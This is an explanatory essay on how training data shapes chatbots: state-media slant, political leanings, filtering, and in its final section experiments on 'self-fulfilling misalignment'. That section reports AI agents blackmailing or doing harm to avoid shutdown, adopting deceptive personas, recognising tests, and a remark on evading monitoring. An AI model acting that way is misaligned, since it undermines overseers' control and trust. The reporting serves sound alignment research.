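This partly answers critics who blame human-like language for public misunderstanding. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it describes a model as "thinking", at least after a single reading. People may react differently to a chatbot that says "I" to them every day, and the study could not detect effects that build up over months.

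A human speaker can change people's views on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before a talk to 70% after it. These people had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and many chatbot users would be less receptive.

Using a chatbot can also change attitudes to AI, whatever the chatbot says about itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either a chatbot or a person. The conversation changed their preferences about confiding in AI, even when they had not chosen the chatbot. An experiment on the effect of what chatbots say about AI would therefore need a comparison group that talks to the same chatbot about something else.

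It would also need more than one measure of opinion. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so many people must feel both. A chatbot could increase the enthusiasm without changing the worry, and a single question about whether AI is good or bad might not detect that change.

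What chatbots say about AI may have only a small effect on users' opinions of it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez and Nikolovski, 2026), a chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy changed people's opinions very little. The effect could be larger when the topic is AI, because users may regard a chatbot as an authority on it. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by adapting the persuasion trials in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), where participants were asked how much they trusted AI in general before and after a conversation with a model. They could make AI the topic of the conversation and ask participants again a few weeks later.

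## Tracing political slant to state media in training data

Researchers can rarely tell from a chatbot's answers where a slant came from, because the training text, the raters and the user's wording all affect them. Government news is easier to trace than most sources because when a ministry sends newspapers a script, the same wording appears in many places at once, and researchers can search training data for it.

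In May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues published *State media control influences large language models* in *Nature*. Five of its six studies trace the influence of Chinese state text from open training data to the answers of commercial chatbots, and the sixth looks for a similar pattern in other countries. The researchers acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

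### Scripted text in an open training set

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of what they call *state-coordinated media*. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

In the first study, the researchers searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training set of web pages with about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared documents by the five-word sequences they contain, on a scale where 0 means no shared sequences and 1 means identical ones, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 for copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that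 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% among documents that named particular political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate for pages about football or the weather. The higher figures matter more because a model presumably learns how to describe Xi mainly from text about him.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from websites that the researchers could identify as government or Chinese news sites. Most of the matching documents shared some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it. Waight and colleagues conclude that official phrases have spread across the Chinese web, where people repeat them without being directly ordered to.

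The researchers also report that matching documents are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it counts state text copied anywhere but only counts Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data and might have removed state-coordinated articles from it. The second study tested whether their models had memorised phrases from such articles. It took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages, then asked five GPT and Claude models to complete each phrase from its first half. A completion counted as memorised if changing fewer than about 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending. By this measure,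 the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

These rates are substantial, since models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. But many of the phrases are stock phrases that appear in a great many speeches and documents, such as one about Xi's thought on "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era". Completing one is good evidence that a model has learned official language, but weaker evidence that it was trained on any particular newspaper. The models also reproduced some three-sentence passages that the researchers had picked at random from widely printed scripts, which is harder to explain unless the articles themselves were in the training data.

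### Training a model on scripted news

Text can be present in training data without affecting a model's answers. To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on three different collections:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
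- other Chinese web pages of similar length

They then gave every version the same English fine-tuning so that it could answer questions. Each version answered 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a Llama model that had received only the fine-tuning.

After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. All three collections made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The matched newspaper articles are the most useful comparison because they cover similar events and come from the same controlled press. If training on Chinese text about China's government were all that mattered, these articles should have had as large an effect as the scripts.

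One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it was. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles answered that China is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system. The version trained on 64,000 scripted news articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

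The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so small shifts in nearly every answer could produce it. Commercial models have probably shifted less. The scripted articles were the last text Llama 2 was trained on before fine-tuning, and the researchers point out that models retain recent text better. Its training data also included little other Chinese text that might have counteracted the scripts. The experiment is strong evidence that scripted news can cause a slant, but we can infer little from it about the size of that slant in ChatGPT or Claude. It also doesn't show that the model amplified the slant, because nobody measured whether Llama's answers were more one-sided than the articles.

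### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on different text, but they can ask it the same question in two languages. If a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, the state media in that text should make those answers more favorable to China's government than the English ones. Prompt language had no such consistent effect in the earlier studies of non-political values.

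In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language, and nine assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which was the translation. For China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other countries, they picked it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

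The average for this control hides differences between questions. Most raters found the Chinese answer more favourable on some of the questions about other countries, and the English answer more favourable on others. The questions covered Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un as well as Joe Biden and the British House of Commons, so opposite slants may have cancelled out.

A larger test, with 828 questions about six countries and with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges instead of people, supports this reading. Several models gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. The slant in Chinese therefore extends to some governments on good terms with Beijing, but not to every government.

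The same test found a gap on questions about China for all four models:

| Model | Pairs in which the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

A model that acts as a judge may have its own slant. Waight and colleagues had three assistants label a sample of the pairs and used those labels to correct for the judges' errors. The correction hardly changed the estimates.

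The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese.

The researchers also estimated that Chinese-speaking WildChat users raised Chinese politics in 1.7% of conversations. About half of the requests in these conversations were for new text, such as school essays and work documents, and about 30% were for information or opinions. A student writing about Party policy may well want the official phrases, so a favourable essay doesn't always mean the chatbot has misled anyone.

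Other causes could produce the same gap between languages. Many Chinese people may sincerely approve of their government and say so online, although decades of controlled news could partly explain that approval. A chatbot might also infer from the language that its user is Chinese and answer agreeably, or its developer might have done less post-training in Chinese. The Llama experiment makes state media a credible cause, but comparing answers in two languages can't distinguish its effect from those of the other causes.

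### Press freedom in 37 countries

If models were simply being agreeable, they would flatter Norway in Norwegian and Turkmenistan in Turkmen. The sixth study offers a check on this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, which reduces the influence of foreign media on text in that language. Four models answered about 134 questions per country in both English and the national language, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, judged which answer was more favourable.

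The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable answers about it were in its national language than in the other language. In the countries with the most press freedom, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. This pattern is hard to explain if models merely favour the user's country.

Three controls make the result more convincing. Waight and colleagues replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language and found much the same pattern, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison was Chinese. They also tried other measures of media freedom. They then asked models about the United States and China in each national language and generally found no link between press freedom and how favourable the answers were, so the languages of less free countries don't make models more positive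 about governments in general. The models' answers in those languages did favour China somewhat.

This is still a correlation between countries that differ in many ways. Several of the least free ones have languages with little text online, so a model may be repeating the few sources it has. The questions also covered up to four leaders per country, usually including two from the opposition, and praise for an opposition leader isn't pro-government. But the pattern held across types of question, and only about an eighth of the questions were about opposition leaders.

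### Do newer models show the same slant?

The journal took almost a year and a half to review the paper, and by May 2026 the companies had retired most of the models in it. The researchers therefore repeated their tests on current models and put the results on a website, as they explain in their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The new tests cover nine models from five companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the site's *Model Audit*, all nine models gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

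The link with press freedom also persisted. In an analysis that adds China as a 38th country, Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much its language favours its government. A correlation of −1 would put every country on a straight line.

Unlike the original study, the repetition used six models as judges for most comparisons, which reduces the influence of any one judge's slant. The researchers also excluded questions that a model refused to answer, while the original study sent refusals to the judges. This matters for models that refuse often, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6% of the questions in the *Cross-National Audit*, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

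DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small language gap on questions about China, with the Chinese answer more pro-China in 59% of the comparisons, because its English answers were also very favourable to China. To detect this, the *Cross-Model Audit* compared different models' answers in the same language and gave each model a strength, such that a model with strength *a* gives the more pro-China answer in *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its comparisons with a model of strength *b*. It estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength at about 40 times the average, so the model should give the more pro-China answer in 40/41, or about 98%, of comparisons with an average model. A model with no language gap can still have a strong slant, and the rules that a developer must follow can affect the slant much more than the language of the prompt does.

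Messing also writes that the newer models memorise state phrases at much higher rates. Part of that increase could come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models received an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment, and their answers could be four times as long. The scoring program accepted a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within the same model avoids this problem, and the newer models still completed state phrases at least as often.

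### State media from 136 countries

China's scripts are unusually easy to trace. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured state media more widely in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training sets. They included every outlet listed by State Media Monitor, which tracks government influence over broadcasters and newspapers. The list ranges from editorially independent outlets like the BBC to government-controlled ones like Russia's RT.

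State media made up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each collection of web pages, but its share was far larger in some smaller languages:

| Language | Pages from state media | Part of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

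The figure for Chinese was 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two numbers are compatible because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight's team counted matching text anywhere. Only 12% of Waight's matches came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The table could therefore understate how far state wording has spread in the other languages too.

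Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again in 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 drop to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. Outlets that keep their work from AI companies may therefore be increasing the share of training data that comes from government-controlled media.

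Such outlets can describe the same event very differently. In Russian state media, "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while in Ukrainian state media "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". English readers, and models trained on English text, are probably exposed to far more of the Russian version from these outlets. Li and colleagues' comparison of the two countries included 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones.

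State media can also affect a chatbot without being in its training data. Many chatbots use *retrieval*, searching for documents and adding them to the prompt before answering. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Four models chose which country a territory belonged to, sometimes with state media articles from the dataset in the prompt. Retrieving one country's articles moved the answers towards that country's claims. A model's answers differed most between languages when the prompt included English-language articles from the country associated with the language of the question. Combining articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages.

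Li and colleagues also conclude that state media made the answers less factual. That claim is weaker, because they measured factuality by agreement with Wikipedia. State media lowered this agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, as expected when Wikipedia is also the standard. The models were also old (GPT-4o was the best known), and they searched a collection of state media instead of the live web, where a chatbot would normally find independent reporting too.

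### Political leanings that nobody coordinated

Training text can lean in one direction without any government's involvement. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the mostly English text behind three open models and used two other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents had no clear leaning, but among those that did, the left outnumbered the right in every dataset:

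| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on American news articles the classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The fine-tuning data is the most lopsided, which matters because Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning caused most of the change in models' stances.

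Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' positions on statements from European voting guides. They scored each issue in the training data by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total. Thirty documents in favour and ten against would give (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. Across the eight issues, these scores correlated at 0.88 with the models' stances, and most models already showed the pattern before post-training.

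The correlation of 0.88 is good evidence that models reproduce the stances in their training data. It isn't evidence that they amplify them, because the correlation would be the same if every model's stance were twice as far from zero as its data's. It is also weaker evidence of cause than the Llama experiment. The stances in the pretraining datasets were very similar, so comparing them can't show that different text would have produced a different model.

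### Filtering, and who decides what to remove

A developer worried about state media could delete it before training, as researchers have proposed for some writing about AI. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this for a model covering 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team first blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda, drawing on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator.

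The remaining Russian text contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that most matching text in Chinese is outside known government and news sites, so filtering by a list of websites won't remove it. Tilde's researchers therefore used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained. They deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which made up about 5% of all Russian documents.

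Such a filter removes text on certain subjects, whatever its slant. It would delete a Kremlin article about the war in Ukraine, but also a Russian exile's essay opposing the war. An article that attacks gay people and a gay Russian's account of her own life could both disappear. The model might absorb less propaganda but also learn less about the arguments against it. Bergmanis and colleagues compared their base model with others on five benchmarks of grammar, reading, knowledge and reasoning, which can't show whether the filter changed the model's political answers.

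Matching text against known scripts, as Waight and colleagues did, would be more precise, but few governments' scripts are available to researchers. Deletion is also a serious loss in languages with little text. Removing all state media would eliminate more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2. No filter can restore what censors kept people from publishing. Adding independent journalism might help more, especially since so much of it has left the open web, but developers would probably have to pay for it.

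Someone must also decide what counts as propaganda. Waight and colleagues avoid the word because people use it to attack media they oppose, and even the label "state-controlled" can change suddenly. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. That change raises the share of American state media pages in Li and colleagues' English data that come from controlled outlets from zero to 58.3%. A developer who deleted every controlled outlet would now remove Voice of America articles from years when State Media Monitor considered it independent. Tilde's use of a Latvian regulator's work raises a similar problem, since it lets one government influence what a model learns about another.

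This objection is a reason to be careful about filters, but not to leave training data alone. Keeping everything is also a choice, and it favours whichever government publishes most. The objection also applies less to some rules than to others. People who disagree about China can still agree on whether a newspaper printed a ministry's script, because that is a question of fact. Whether an article is anti-Western depends much more on the reader.

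Even a rule that removes text based on its origin needs exceptions, because governments also coordinate useful information. Waight and colleagues concluded from a smaller test that official vaccination schedules can also influence models' answers. A developer who removed all government-scripted text could make a chatbot less reliable about when a child needs a measles vaccine. Publishing the list of deleted sources would at least let outsiders notice such mistakes and object.

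## Experiments that train models on stories about AI

Chatbots repeat human ideas about AI when they describe themselves, and may also act on those ideas. Many receive an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant" before the user's first message. The model then continues the text as it predicts an AI assistant would. Its predictions draw partly on novels, film plots, news and research papers in which AI systems deceive people and resist shutdown. If most of the AI systems described in its training data are treacherous, the model might therefore behave treacherously too.

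Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named this idea *self-fulfilling misalignment*. An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which Turner posted as TurnTrout (2025), discusses warnings about AI as well as fiction. A blog post predicting that powerful models will have bad goals could make a model trained on it more likely to have them.

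Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives some early evidence that models can pick up behaviour from text about AI in their training data. Researchers fine-tuned a model on text that included the sentences "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic also reported that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. The company thought the likely source was transcripts of its own published research on deception, which had got into the training data.

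A model could also learn to avoid shutdown from the large amount of text people have written about not wanting to die. Turner cited an analysis that looked for the training text behind a model's stated preference to keep running. The top match was a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Bronson Schoen pointed out in a comment on Turner's post that the next match was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake.

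### Four models with different reading about AI

A proper test needs models that differ only in what they have read about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained such models from scratch, at about $35,000 each. All four had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from roughly 550 billion tokens, mostly web text:

- The *unfiltered* model read the web text as it was.
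- The *filtered* model read the same kind of text without most of the writing about AI. A list of terms flagged about 9% of the data, and the researchers filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- A third model read the unfiltered text plus *bad examples*, machine-written documents in which an AI does something harmful in a high-stakes situation. These made up about 1% of its training data.
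- A fourth read the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of *good examples*, in which an AI faces the same situations and behaves well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The harmful action always offers the AI some incentive, such as more resources or continued operation. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose. They averaged its answers over eight versions of the prompt, half of which reversed the order of the options.

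The bad and good examples covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, so they could test whether any effect extended to new situations.

On the questions the documents covered, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with bad examples 51% and the model with good examples 9%. On the held-out questions, the unfiltered model and the model with bad examples both chose the harmful action 40% of the time, the filtered model 22% and the model with good examples 6%.

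The difference between the unfiltered and filtered models is the most direct evidence of how people's actual writing about AI affects models. But it doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil machines, because the filter crudely removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, including friendly and purely technical writing.

The unfiltered model's score is also close to the 50% that random guessing would produce. That model was the most inclined to choose options by position, which pulls a score towards 50%. Take a hypothetical model that always picks the first option on 40% of questions and picks the harmful action on 30% of the rest. Because the researchers reversed the order half the time, it would score 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 38%, instead of 30%. The position effect was modest for most prompts, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

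Good examples had a much larger effect, but each described an AI in much the same situation as a test question, choosing the right option and explaining why. That made them more like an answer key than ordinary stories. The held-out questions are a fairer test, though Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about similar dangers.

Tice and colleagues also tried training models on fiction. One collection consisted of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character. Neither worked nearly as well as the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that too much of the text in fiction is about scenery and other characters, or that their small models couldn't apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision.

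### What survives post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table gives the share of harmful choices before and after this post-training. In the "after" columns, the models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two other models were trained on bad or good examples only at the very end of pretraining, and on about a tenth as many.

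| Model | Covered questions, before | Covered questions, after | Held-out questions, before | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% | 40% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% | 22% | 23% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 21% | 40% | 15% |
| Bad examples at the end | 74% | 43% | 68% | 38% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Good examples at the end | 1% | 9% | 1% | 9% |

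The benefit of good examples persisted. But the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining ended up choosing the harmful action less often than the unfiltered model, the opposite of what we would expect if text about bad AI simply made a model bad. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they didn't test this. They also couldn't explain why the model's rate of harmful choices had already fallen sharply near the end of pretraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples. They trained only one model for each mixture of text, so some of these differences could be chance variation between training runs.

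Adding bad examples at the end of pretraining had the effect the hypothesis predicts, even on held-out questions, and part of the effect remained after post-training. This is the study's best evidence that text about misbehaving AI can make a model choose harmful actions. But writing about AI is normally scattered through the training data, so the model with bad examples throughout pretraining was trained more like a normal chatbot than this one was.

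These results don't show amplification. The AI in the bad examples chose harm every time, while the models chose it in at most 74% of their answers. Nobody measured how often AI systems behave badly in the ordinary web text, so we can't tell whether the unfiltered model's 45% is higher than the rate in that text.

Other parts of training can matter as much as documents about AI. The researchers gave the same test to OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size that wasn't trained on their documents. With the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 8% of the time, slightly less often than the model trained on good examples. The experiment's post-training also did little to address the dangers in the test, since its safety data mainly covered toxic or dangerous requests from users and included little about deception or power-seeking by the AI. Training directly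 against those behaviors might remove more of the pretraining effect.

How long the effect lasts is uncertain. The December 2025 summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum reported that further training on harmless material pushed models back towards their earlier rates. The 2026 version found that models did not revert after training on nearly 1.9 million conversations about coding and multiple-choice questions. But good examples did not clearly protect models against harmful material. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models misbehave in unrelated conversations.

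A smaller study of a different value found a much less lasting effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated being a helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on chats with similar content. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated chat examples. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the chats, so the gap may be due more to quantity than to format.

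Training on the good examples also lowered the average score across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. The unfiltered model averaged 49%, compared with 45% for the model trained on good examples throughout and 47% for the model given them only at the end.

The main limitation of Tice and colleagues' study is that it tested models by asking them to choose between two options. Picking the harmless option is easier than behaving well over a long task with tools and a goal, and their models were too small for tasks like that.

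### What Anthropic concluded about Claude

Anthropic has tested larger models in situations where they act. In fictional workplace scenarios, AI agents from several companies sometimes did serious harm to avoid shutdown or reach a goal, a failure that Anthropic calls *agentic misalignment*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for it in Claude 4:

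1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Claude had picked it up from other training, such as training for ability.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on tendencies from pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, so the model had little practice at behaving well as an agent. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a different name, which suggests that safety training had partly tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Further reinforcement training for harmlessness reduced the misbehaviour, which is evidence against such training having caused it.

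This conclusion is about what safety training failed to correct. The researchers were more tentative about where the tendency came from, writing that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. On X, Anthropic wrote that it believed the behaviour first came from online writing in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

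Some press coverage was more definite. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) has a similar headline, but the article quotes the words "most likely".

The post describes no experiment that could establish this. Anthropic would have needed to pretrain a model without science fiction and compare it with Claude, roughly as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale. Claude could also have learned the behaviour from many other human stories, including thrillers in which desperate people threaten their enemies. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article suggested that a capable AI could arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning, without having read about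 HAL, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

### Stories about admirable AIs

Anthropic's remedy included stories. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write fiction in which an AI follows Claude's *constitution*, the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on a general set of chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats, although the stories did not cover the test scenarios.

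They then built a much larger collection that combined the fiction with machine-written blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers discussing the constitution. The best mixture reduced the rate of misbehaviour in one set of scenarios from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced the rates of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI stayed calm or set boundaries. The researchers aren't sure whether these details matter, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

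The effect also lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller Claude model the same reinforcement training for harmlessness, and the versions that had already been trained on constitution documents kept their lead.

It isn't clear why fiction worked here but did so poorly for Tice and colleagues. Claude is far larger than their models, which may make it better at drawing general lessons from stories. The content may also matter, since Anthropic's stories were about an AI's decisions and its reasons for them, while the AI in the rewritten classics was often a minor character. The two groups used different tests too, so their results may not conflict.

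Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. Claude Opus 4 had misbehaved in up to 96% of runs. The improvement is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for stories than it may appear:

- Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did.
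- From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic combined documents and stories with better chat examples and more varied reinforcement training, so the final scores can't isolate the effect of any one of them.
- Newer models may recognise a test. The experiments used models pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios, but later models may have read about them. Transformer cites a finding by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned being in a test in over 80% of runs in some evaluations. Sonnet 4 had inferred this in less than 10%.

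Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. In a later post, Anthropic (2026) described further searches for such failures, conducted that summer in simulations with models from six companies.

### Human characters can have the same effect

If a model learns how to behave from stories about AI, it might also learn from stories about people who resemble it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In most of them, one person politely asked for advice and another gave it. In 100, the person seeking advice turned rude, and the helper gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

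The researchers then had another model hold ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations where the simulated user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on polite stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. So stories that made up less than 2% of the fine-tuning data taught the model a trait and when to show it.

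Another experiment fine-tuned a model on stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The model more often took up the habit of the helpful characters, who were more like the assistant it had learned to be. When a prompt told a model to act unhelpfully, it borrowed more from the dismissive characters.

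This complicates the case for removing stories about evil AI from training data. A novel about a courteous doctor who poisons his patients might influence a chatbot more than one about a killer robot, because the doctor talks more like a chatbot. Similarly, Anthropic's stories might have worked just as well with kind human characters. No published experiment seems to have compared training on the same stories told about an AI and about a person. The effect may also be weaker in pretraining, where a few thousand stories would be a tiny part of the text.

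### Is the training text worth changing?

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that pretraining is "a minority influence" on whether a model ends up aligned, and that post-training matters much more. Anthropic's experiments give this view some support. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour in three types of scenario from 22% to about 1%. In a second experiment, which started from a model with very little safety training, over 300 million tokens of constitution documents and stories reduced the rate in one type of scenario from over 60% to 25%. The different starting models make the comparison rough, but training on the advice was clearly efficient.

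By contrast, Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining reduced harmful choices far more than their post-training did. But their post-training was poorly matched to the test. Settling the disagreement will probably require a larger model that gets both good examples and safety training aimed at the same dangers.

Raymond Arnold, commenting as Raemon on TurnTrout's post, expects the problem to matter mainly for early generations of advanced AI. He argues that a much more capable system would discover the advantages of deception for itself. Turner replied that knowing about deception is different from being inclined to deceive, and that he worries about the inclination. Tice and colleagues' good examples support that distinction. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and the model trained on them seldom chose the harmful option even though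 its training data described it.

For developers who do want to change the training text, adding good examples looks more promising than filtering. In Tice and colleagues' tests, models trained with added good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time after post-training, and also filtering out AI discourse lowered that rate only to 7%. Filtering also removes writing that a model might need to help researchers with AI safety. A third option is to keep all the text but label the harmful portrayals, so that the model learns to distinguish them from examples to follow. The case for filtering is stronger for detailed accounts of how researchers monitor and test AI. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that a model without them would have to work out on its own how to evade those measures, and might make mistakes that give it away.

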